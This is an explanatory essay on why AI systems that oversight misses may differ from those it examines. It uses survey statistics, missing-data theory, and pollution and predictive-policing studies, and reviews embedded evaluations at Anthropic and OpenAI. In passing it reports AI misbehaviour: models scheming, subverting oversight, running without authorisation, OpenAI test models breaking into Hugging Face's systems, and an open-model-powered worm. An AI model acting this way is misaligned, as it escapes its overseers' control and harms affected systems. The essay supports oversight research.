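# Why the AI systems that oversight does not see differ from those it does

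## What does oversight of AI see, and why does the rest matter?

Oversight of artificial intelligence means finding out how AI systems behave and how the companies behind them handle risk, so that someone can act when something is wrong. Developers do part of this work on their own products, and government institutes, outside auditors, regulators, researchers and journalists do the rest. They test only some models, read only some logs and hear about only some accidents, but people use the results to judge AI systems in general. This is safe only if the systems that weren't examined are like those that were, and there is often reason to think they aren't.

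### The main forms of oversight

Before a model goes public, its developer and sometimes outside testers evaluate how it behaves by giving it tasks and attacking it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that these tests cover the failures testers thought of, under controlled conditions, and that real use may produce others.

Once people are using the model, the provider can monitor how they use it. Automated classifiers screen users' inputs and the model's outputs, and slower checks review flagged exchanges and stored logs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a broader kind of monitoring that also draws on data from applications that embed the model and on records of harm.

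An audit examines the firm as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a process in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against standards.

Incident reporting begins after something has gone wrong, when a company or a bystander notifies an authority or submits a report to a public database. California law, for instance, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

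Signs of trouble are spread across model providers, cloud hosts and the firms that build on a model, and Sidhu and colleagues note that no single organisation can see all of them.

### Population, frame and coverage

A statement about how safe AI is has to refer to a definite collection of things, such as models, firms, deployments or conversations, which statisticians call the population. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining the population with a question of fixed form: among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many of these harmful events occur in this period? Its example asks how many conversations there are per year in which a US user turns to a chatbot for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The population is every conversation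 in which US users seek such support, on every service, including services whose logs no researcher will ever read.

Calculating a rate of harm from incidents requires the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) draws on 487 public disclosures about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves). It states that it cannot supply a failure rate because it is a selection and has no count of all the agents running.

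The frame is the list of cases an overseer knows of and could examine. Groves and Couper write in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse* that in a well-run survey, the frame includes the whole population and every member has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Overseers of AI often fall far short of this. Companies run models internally, sometimes without ever releasing them, and regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what they can do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls the problem circular, because overseers need information that they could compel companies to provide only if oversight were already in place.

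Coverage is the share of the population that somebody examines. The population includes all the systems, not just those on a list, so an auditor who examines every system on a list that holds half of them has a coverage of 50%. The other half is the unobserved remainder, which may consist of systems the auditor has never heard of, systems the law exempts, or systems the auditor happened not to examine.

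The detection rate is the chance that an examiner finds a problem when the case they are examining has one. Oversight can have high coverage but a low detection rate if it checks everything shallowly, or low coverage but a high detection rate if it checks a few cases thoroughly. Low coverage and a low detection rate need different remedies.

### Four steps from a problem to a known problem

The people responsible for oversight learn of a problem only if four conditions are met: the AI system is on their list of systems, somebody examines it, the examination reveals the problem, and whoever finds the problem reports it. Epidemiologists use a similar sequence. *Quantifying the basic reproduction number and underestimated fraction of Mpox cases worldwide* distinguishes between infected people who never seek care, those whom doctors misdiagnose, and those whose cases doctors diagnose correctly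 but do not report.

The losses multiply. Take 1,000 real problems and some invented shares:

| Step | Share that passes | Problems left |
|---|---|---|
| The system is on the list | 80% | 800 |
| Somebody examines it | 50% | 400 |
| The examination reveals the problem | 75% | 300 |
| The finder reports it | 33% | about 100 |

Nine in ten problems stay unknown, although no single step looks disastrous. *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* used the same arithmetic. It estimated the proportion of cases that passed each step, multiplied the proportions, and took the inverse to get the number of actual cases for each reported one. The equivalent number here is ten problems for each known one. The multiplication is valid only if each proportion is measured among the problems that passed the previous step. An overseer who knows that 80% of all systems are on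 the list cannot assume that 80% of the *faulty* systems are.

If better methods raised testers' detection rate to 100%, reported problems would rise from about 100 to about 133. The 600 problems in systems that nobody listed or nobody examined would still go unreported.

### The arithmetic of the unseen

Let c be coverage, s the rate of failure among the cases an overseer sees, and u the rate among the unseen. The overall rate is then a weighted average:

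overall rate = c·s + (1 − c)·u

An overseer who reports s as though it held for everything makes an error equal to s minus the overall rate, which simplifies to

error = (1 − c)·(s − u)

This error is selection bias. Its size is the share of systems that oversight does not see, multiplied by the difference in failure rate between seen and unseen systems. It is therefore zero only if oversight sees every system or both groups fail at the same rate. Even a small unseen share can matter if those systems fail at a very different rate.

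Survey researchers have used the formula for decades, with people who don't answer in place of unseen systems. Groves and Couper illustrate it with quarterly spending on clothing, where respondents spend $201 on average. If 40% of people don't respond and they spend an average of $228, the survey's estimate is $10.80 too low. If only 5% don't respond but they spend an average of $501, the estimate is $15 too low, a larger error despite the much higher response rate.

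In practice, one term of the formula is usually unknown. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, a study of the people who did not take part in the 1980 General Social Survey in the United States, points out that researchers know how many people are missing but have no measurements of them. An overseer of AI may be worse off, because if the list is incomplete, the overseer has to guess c as well.

Suppose an overseer examines 900,000 out of a million uses of AI systems. This 90% coverage is generous. One in 10,000 of the examined uses fails, compared with one in 100 of the 100,000 unexamined uses. Assume for now that the overseer detects every failure in the uses it examines.

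| | Uses | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 900,000 | 0.01% | 90 |
| Unseen | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.109% | 1,090 |

The overall failure rate is about eleven times the observed rate, and about 92% of the failures happen in cases nobody observes. If the overseer detects only half of the failures in the cases it observes, instead of all of them, it records 45 failures and reports a rate of 0.005%. The overall rate is then about 22 times the reported rate.

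Raising coverage does not always help, because the benefit depends on which cases are added. Suppose the overseer extends coverage from 90% to 95% by adding 50,000 uses that were easy to reach, which fail at the same low rate as those already seen and so add five failures. The overseer now has 95 failures in 950,000 uses, still 0.01%, and the true rate is still 0.109%. The remaining 50,000 uses hold 995 failures, so the unseen rate has roughly doubled, cancelling the whole gain in coverage. The US National Academies similarly note that more effort and money would solve the problem in surveys if bias fell in a straight line as response rates rose, but research has shown that it does not.

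Incomplete coverage also distorts comparisons. Two developers might both have failure rates of 0.01% in examined uses and 1% in unexamined uses. If oversight covers 99% of one developer's uses and 90% of the other's, their recorded failure rates are identical, but the second has more than five times as many failures per use overall. Groves and Couper show the same effect for differences between two groups in a survey, where the errors cancel if the response rates are equal and can be large if they are not.

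The bias can also be in the opposite direction. An inspector who goes only where there is already suspicion will tend to see a higher failure rate than the population has, and will overstate the danger by reporting that rate as typical. A raw count that leaves out unseen cases, by contrast, can only be too low or exactly right, provided the recorded failures are real. Mengesha and colleagues therefore treat the number of harms in public databases as a lower bound on the true number.

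### Missing at random and missing not at random

Whether s and u differ depends on why cases go unexamined. In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by cause, and Stef van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the categories using the example of a weighing scale.

Say a clerk weighs parcels and some readings are missing. If the scale's battery died one afternoon, the gaps have nothing to do with the parcels, and the data are "missing completely at random". The average of the recorded weights is then a fair estimate of the average for all the parcels.

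Or the scale may lose more readings on a soft surface than on a hard one. If the clerk noted the surface each time, and the losses on any given surface are due to chance, the data are "missing at random". The name is confusing, because the losses do follow a pattern, but the clerk can correct for it by averaging the readings from each surface separately and weighting the two averages by the number of parcels placed on each surface.

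The bad case is when the scale fails more often under heavy parcels. Whether a weight is recorded then depends on the weight itself, so the data are "missing not at random". The recorded average is too low, but no one can tell this from the recorded weights alone, because a shop with a working scale and few heavy parcels could have produced the same readings.

In the formula, s and u are equal apart from chance when the battery dies, and equal within each group when the surface is soft. When the scale is overloaded, they differ even within groups. Survey guidelines from the University of Michigan call the mechanism "ignorable" in the first two cases, with the warning that one may ignore the mechanism but not the missing data. For the overloaded scale, van Buuren suggests looking for evidence about why readings go missing, or recalculating under several assumptions about those readings.

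An AI counterpart of the overloaded scale would be a company that turns down an outside test because its own staff have already seen the model misbehave.

### Why more of the same data does not help

More examination helps if it covers systems that oversight does not already see. More logs from the same customers, or more tests of the same public models, only make the estimate of s more precise.

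In the example above, the usual 95% confidence interval around the observed rate runs from about 0.008% to 0.012%, far below the true rate of 0.109%. With a hundred times as much data, or 90 million seen uses out of 100 million, the interval would be ten times narrower but centered on the same wrong rate. Meng (2018) calls this the Big Data Paradox ("the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves") in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*.

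Meng also gives an exact expression for the error of any sample average, however the sample came about:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population on record, which we have been calling coverage, and σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity, which is larger when cases vary more. The correlation between a case's value and its being on record is ρ. For two groups, seen and unseen, the expression reduces to (1 − c)(s − u). Even a small correlation can cause a large error. In the million-use example, ρ is about −0.09, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible, but it is enough to leave 92% of the failures unseen. With that ρ, the 900,000 examined uses estimate the overall rate no more accurately than a random sample of about 1,100 from the whole million would on average.

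A random draw works well because whether a case is recorded depends on chance rather than on the case's value, which keeps ρ close to zero. Meng compares this to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred it well, a spoonful is enough, however big the pot is.

Polling has real examples. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump. Even a correlation that small would make 2.3 million responses about as informative as a random sample of 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that in a 2024 election poll, the errors for Trump were within the expected margin in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but were more than ten standard deviations out in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate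 US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley and colleagues describe a survey with about 250,000 responses a week that greatly overestimated COVID-19 vaccination, while a survey of about 1,000 people came close.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccine paper, raises two objections. First, when researchers calculate ρ from a survey's total error, it also reflects every other kind of error, such as people answering wrongly, so a large value does not prove that selection caused the error. Second, a survey can be wrong about levels and still be useful for following trends. Both objections seem fair, and Mengesha and colleagues rely on something like the second when they track changes in AI harm instead of absolute amounts. But a trend among seen cases applies to all cases only if the unseen ones change similarly. If the failure rate among the 100,000 unseen uses doubles to 2%, the overall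 rate nearly doubles, from 0.109% to 0.209%, while the observed rate stays at 0.01%.

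## Which AI systems and uses does oversight reach today?

Nobody can say what share of AI use oversight reaches in late 2026, because there is no count of all AI use. Researchers have made partial counts, mostly of AI agents. For everything else, there are only descriptions of who has access to what.

Overseers also differ in how much of a model they can see. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues look at several sources of evidence about a model, including its behaviour, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the activity inside its network. With most commercial models, the public sees little beyond the behaviour. The developer can see the rest and decides how much to show others. An evaluator who sees only behaviour can still examine a model, but will probably detect a smaller share of problems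 than one who can also read its reasoning.

### Chat services and business customers

When people use a chatbot through the developer's own website or app, the developer runs the model and handles the whole conversation, so its classifiers and log reviews could reach nearly every conversation. There is no industry-wide figure for how much developers check, or for how many conversations a person or a stronger model reviews more closely. Any such figure would also need to specify which harm was checked for, because a classifier that detects questions about weapons may scan every message without checking any for bad medical advice.

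Outsiders see much less of these services. Independent evaluators and government testers can open accounts and ask the chatbot their own questions, but to learn how it answers other people, they need logs from the company or from users who choose to share them.

Businesses usually use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The model's developer can read this traffic unless the contract provides for zero data retention, which means the developer stores nothing after answering. If a business buys access through a cloud provider, the requests go to the provider's machines, and what the developer sees depends on the developer's agreement with the provider.

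The companies that supply a model don't see what a business customer does with the model's answers. If an insurer uses a model to draft decisions on claims, the provider receives claim summaries and returns drafts, but only the insurer knows which drafts its staff sent out and which customers appealed. The insurer can't tell whether a fault in its drafts also turned up at other insurers. An outside evaluator would need the cooperation of both the provider and the insurer to trace a bad decision from the model to the person it harmed. There is no public figure for the share of business use that anyone examines, or even for the share that developers can read.

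### Agents built on other companies' models

Agents are the best-documented category, though the documents mostly cover what developers disclose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Some of these agents come from model developers, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. The researchers found no public information for 17% of all entries (227 of 1,350) and 56% of entries on safety (135 of 240). Only four agents had a public safety evaluation of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it.

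These are gaps in disclosure, and some developers may have run tests that they never published. Staufer and colleagues gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, and 23% replied, but only four offered substantive comments. The researchers did not test the agents themselves, so the Index doesn't show how many of the 26 agents without a public evaluation are unsafe, or how many are untested.

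The list of 30 agents is also short. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose agents that the public could use without programming skills, if the product or its developer was prominent enough. These rules exclude agents that companies build for their own use and specialist agents for work such as legal analysis. AIAgentsList, an online directory with looser standards, has more than 600 products.

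Researchers can also study agents by counting the tools that developers give them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers 177,000 tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, and tracks downloads from two public software repositories between November 2024 and January 2026. General-purpose tools, which work in open settings such as the web, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Of the downloads of general-purpose tool servers (the programs that supply tools to an agent), 94% included the ability to act, for instance by controlling a browser or running arbitrary code. Of the downloaded tools that only gather information, 95% worked in narrow settings, for instance by fetching data from one service.

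The study concludes that agents are taking the actions with potentially serious consequences in the least controlled environments. But downloads are a rough guide to use, because automated software builds can download the same package thousands of times, while a tool a company writes for itself may never appear in a public repository. The figures are better evidence of what developers are equipping agents to do than of how often agents do it.

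Nearly all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so three developers can see a lot of agent traffic. Each can see the requests that reach its model and any results the agent sends back. But if an agent changes a customer's database and something breaks a week later, the evidence is in the customer's systems. The people affected may not know an agent was involved, because most agents in the Index do not identify themselves as AI by default.

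Testing the underlying model only partly fills this gap. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, warned that evaluators who test only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. She said that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, and that testing a complete agent is still expensive. A thorough evaluation of a model therefore doesn't cover every agent that uses it.

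### Open-weight models

Although open-weight models are the hardest kind to monitor in use, they are the easiest to examine. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one, test it, study its internal activity and repeat another evaluator's experiment. Solaiman notes that repeating a test may require access to the weights.

Once people run the model on machines they own or rent, however, the developer no longer receives their prompts or the model's outputs. A cloud company that rents out machines can see how much computing power a customer uses, but usually not what the model is doing with it. Government testers and independent evaluators can study the downloaded file, but this doesn't show them what other people do with their copies.

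Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that incident reporting should cover every company involved in deployment, because developers have trouble observing incidents with these models. They cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models, running locally, to power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer would have no log of the attack.

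There is no reliable figure for how much of the world's AI use happens this way. Download counts don't measure it, because one download might serve a hobbyist for an afternoon or a company with a million customers, and people can copy and modify the file without downloading it again.

### Internal deployment

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise while a developer's own staff use a model, often long before its release. A misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) might start running without authorisation inside the company or interfere with the training of its successor.

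Normally, only the developer has the logs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour among the company's measures for internal deployment. OpenAI has also published its own figure for the share of internal traffic it monitors. There is no such figure for the whole industry, and no public count of the models companies use internally.

Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. One of its examples is whether the company's monitors cover every internal deployment. An outsider cannot determine this by testing the model, because that requires the company's list of where the model runs.

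### Which models do outside evaluators examine?

OpenAI says that since the launch of GPT-4 it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before deployment. For GPT-5, outside organisations tested the model's ability to work autonomously for long stretches, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. They also tested for deception, subversion of oversight, and scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. In July 2026, Apollo Research assessed GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with other recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints.

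Until recently, though, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, in which OpenAI models under test broke into that company's systems, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it carries out embedded evaluations, but it seems right that a test just before release cannot examine what earlier versions were doing months before.

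There seems to be no public count of models released with and without an outside evaluation. The closest figure is the four agents out of 30 in the Index, but it isn't limited to outside evaluations. Any count would also depend on what counts as a model. The share with an outside evaluation must be tiny if each update or modified copy of an open-weight model counts separately, but it may be high if only the flagship models of the largest companies count.

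### The terms at Anthropic

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. It warns that the commitment may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive this kind of access. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within categories defined in advance, and it decides what information falls into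 those categories. The company compares the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise.

An earlier review had much narrower terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on an internal report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic had the right to block publication, although it made no redactions. Reviewers working this way can find weaknesses in the company's argument, but they are much less likely to find problems that the company left out of the report or never noticed.

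In November, METR published a study, conducted with far more access, of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR was able to disclose that there were redactions and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

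Access of this kind can still change what the public learns. In METR's accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### The terms at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors, each with a separate assignment.

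Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them during training, evaluations and internal use. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within that run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

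Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, that gives the nonprofit research lab's staff access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, selected alignment evaluations and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves the staff and pays for computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff for the work. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

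Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee could learn of a problem in such a model that the public report would have to omit. Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

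Critics think this falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not pre-approved. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

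The criticism about employees seems the most serious one for coverage. Assessors with a fixed list of models and records can examine those very well and may find problems that OpenAI missed, but they are less able to discover that the list is incomplete. One of the few ways they might find out is by talking to an engineer whom nobody had thought to pre-approve.

These arrangements are new and cover two companies. At OpenAI, they cover a selection of models and training runs. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

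### What can governments examine?

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works like licensing in practice. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. The public cannot tell what the framework covers, and officials would not provide details, according to The Information's early November report, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

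The European Union has stronger formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The power to evaluate models extends oversight only when the Commission uses it, and there seems to be no public tally of the models it has evaluated. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers internal testing, which may put such testing beyond the Commission's reach.

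A law's definition of a model can also leave systems off an overseer's list. New York's RAISE Act, a new reporting law, covers models based on the money and computing power needed to train them. Matias and Zhang object that such thresholds cannot account for agents, whose risk depends on how much autonomy they have, which tools they can use and where people deploy them. The law could cover an expensive model that only answers questions but miss a cheap one that controls a payment system.

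The table shows how far oversight reaches each category. Most of the last column is effectively blank. The two figures in the row on agents measure what developers publish, which may be less than what they test.

| Category | What somebody sees | What stays out of view | Known size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat services | Developers can screen and store conversations | Outsiders see only their own tests and the logs that others share | No industry figure |
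| Business access | Developers or cloud providers handle requests; customers see the results | No one party sees both the model's workings and the consequences | No figure |
| Agents built on others' models | Developers see traffic to their models; some agents have public documents | Later effects in customers' systems; agents that companies build for themselves | 26 of 30 prominent agents lacked a public safety evaluation of their own, and 56% of safety entries were empty (Staufer and colleagues) |
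| Open-weight models run privately | Anyone can examine the model | Only the people running it see the use | No figure; downloads do not measure use |
| Internal deployment | Developers hold the logs; a few evaluators have access at Anthropic and OpenAI | Most internal models and uses, for everyone outside the company | No count of models; OpenAI gives a monitoring figure for its own traffic |

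## How does a gap in coverage turn into a bias?

Incomplete coverage makes AI systems look safer than they are when s − u, the failure rate in seen cases minus the rate in unseen cases, is negative, and more dangerous when it is positive. The sign depends on how cases come to be seen. At least six things can make the two groups differ, or appear to differ.

| Route | What happens | How the seen look beside the unseen |
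|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Overseers examine the cases they suspect | Worse |
| Feedback | Past findings decide where overseers search next | Worse, even if the two groups are alike |
| Volunteering | Firms choose whether to submit to examination | Usually better |
| Weak detection | Examiners miss problems that are hard to find | Better than they really are |
| Displacement | Risky activity moves to where nobody is watching | Better |
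| Changed behaviour | People or systems act differently under observation | Usually better |

Someone who knows only that oversight is incomplete therefore can't tell whether its results are too alarming or too reassuring.

### Targeting

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 factories, 100 of which pollute heavily. Inspectors visit the 200 that look most suspicious and find 60 of the heavy polluters. Heavy polluters make up 30% of the factories they visited, 5% of the other 800, and 10% overall. If the regulator quotes 30% as the rate for all factories, it makes the problem look three times as common as it is. But 60 is too low as a count of all heavy polluters, because the other 40 are among the factories the inspectors didn't visit.

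Now suppose the instruments miss two thirds of the heavy polluters that the inspectors visit. The inspectors record 20 in 200, or 10%. This matches the true overall rate only because the selection error and the detection error cancel out, so better instruments would make the published rate less accurate.

Researchers can also test how good inspectors' suspicions are by sending the inspectors to places chosen at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, did this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They randomly divided 960 industrial plants into two groups of 480. In one group, the regulator chose which plants to inspect, as usual. In the other, it doubled the rate of inspection and had to assign the extra visits at random. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a plant belonged to.

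The extra inspections had little effect on pollution. According to the supplement to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), about 61% of pollution readings in the comparison group were within the legal limit at the end. Extra inspections raised the share within the limit by roughly four percentage points, an effect barely distinguishable from chance. They made no detectable difference to the share of readings above twice, five times or ten times the limit.

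Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect to poor targeting, since the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose. Inspectors usually visited half of all plants less than once a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest could receive ten visits. Using a model fitted to the experiment's data, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the visits inspectors chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would.

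The inspectors seem to have had clues beyond plants' past records about which plants were polluting heavily. After the experiment, the researchers took their own pollution readings and did not share them with the regulator. Over the next year, plants in the comparison group that emitted at least five times the limit received about 0.67 more inspections each than plants within the limit. The average for all plants was 1.4 inspections. The estimate is imprecise, but the general pattern of dirtier plants receiving more visits held even when Duflo and colleagues accounted for the regulator's own recent readings.

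For a regulator like this one, s is higher than u, so its inspection results make the state's factories look dirtier than they are. However, the study also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so many dirty plants may be among those it rarely visits. Poor information can also make the imbalance worse by giving a regulator a reason to concentrate its visits. In the researchers' simulations, a regulator that could observe only a small part of the variation in pollution did best by concentrating on the few plants that looked dirtiest, while one with better information did best by spreading its visits more widely.

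The threefold advantage comes from a model of one regulator, and it measures how much pollution the visits prevented, not how well they would reveal the total amount. The experiment covered only plants already on the regulator's list, so it gives no information about unregistered ones. AI overseers would need comparable clues to target their checks as well. A factory's smoke may be visible from the road, but a model's misbehaviour inside a company may leave no sign that an outsider could notice.

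### Feedback in a model with two neighbourhoods

Targeting is riskier when overseers' only clues are their own past findings. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this with an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory.

In a simple model, one police officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Otherwise the urn stays the same. The mix of balls therefore reflects the crimes recorded so far and also sets the odds for the next day's patrol.

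Suppose first that crime is equally common in both places. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, about 90% of new records will come from A, which appears to confirm that A has 90% of the crime. The urn therefore doesn't drift towards half red and half black. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting mix and early luck. An urn that starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones will usually end up close to 60% red. If it starts with one of each, every final share is equally likely.

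Now suppose that a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. In proportion to crime, B should get about 52.4% of the patrols. This is how the urn departs from that:

1. When half the balls are black, B gets 52.4% of the new balls, because the officer visits both places equally often and finds slightly more in B.
2. B's share of the urn therefore rises above half, and the officer starts to go there more often.
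3. More visits to B produce more records from B. Once 90% of the balls are black, B gets about 90.8% of the new ones.
4. Whatever the mix, B's share of the new balls is larger than its share of the existing ones, so its share of the urn keeps growing.

Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols approaches 100% over time. A, where crime is almost as common, then gets practically no patrols and adds practically nothing to the record.

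But reaching this limit can take an extremely long time. If both neighbourhoods start with the same large number of balls, B typically reaches 90% only after the urn has grown to billions of times its original size. The drift is faster when the difference in crime is bigger, or when old records are discarded, as they are in real prediction software that uses only recent data.

### The Oakland drug records

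Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) examined what happens with real police data. Lum and Isaac used PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will occur from the type, place and time of past crimes. They needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police, so they chose illegal drug use, which a large US health survey covers. They applied the survey's 2011 results to a simulated population with the same make-up as Oakland, California, and compared the estimated number of drug users in each part of the city with police records.

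Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were not white and had low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents for extra patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. In a further simulation, they assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into the algorithm. Its forecasts for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

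The baseline is open to objection because it comes from a national survey, where some respondents may conceal their drug use, and because it places drug use where people live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. Some error of this kind must remain, but it is hard to see how it could explain a 200-fold difference.

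According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it does not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair defence of the product, but in making it PredPol also concedes that drug records are unreliable. HRDAG answers that the argument applies to any police record that reflects where officers look or who calls them, and that drug crime was the type for which there was other data to compare with police records.

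The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. It also reports that PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but it can't show that either was unbiased, because both may have relied on the same skewed records.

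The evidence that Oakland's drug records were unrepresentative seems strong, but the evidence for the feedback loop is weaker because Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% increase instead of observing it.

### Can overseers break the loop?

Ensign and colleagues ran their urn model on the Oakland figures. The two areas with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, and 1% of the balls were removed each day to imitate software that discards old data. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. In the simulation, it ended up with all the patrols.

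The error is much smaller if some records arrive regardless of where the officer goes, for example because residents call the police. Ensign and colleagues stress that some error remains. With their formula, if reports and patrol findings have equal weight, the first Oakland area gets about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, B gets 53.6% instead of 52.4%. These errors are small, but the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime in proportion to how much there is.

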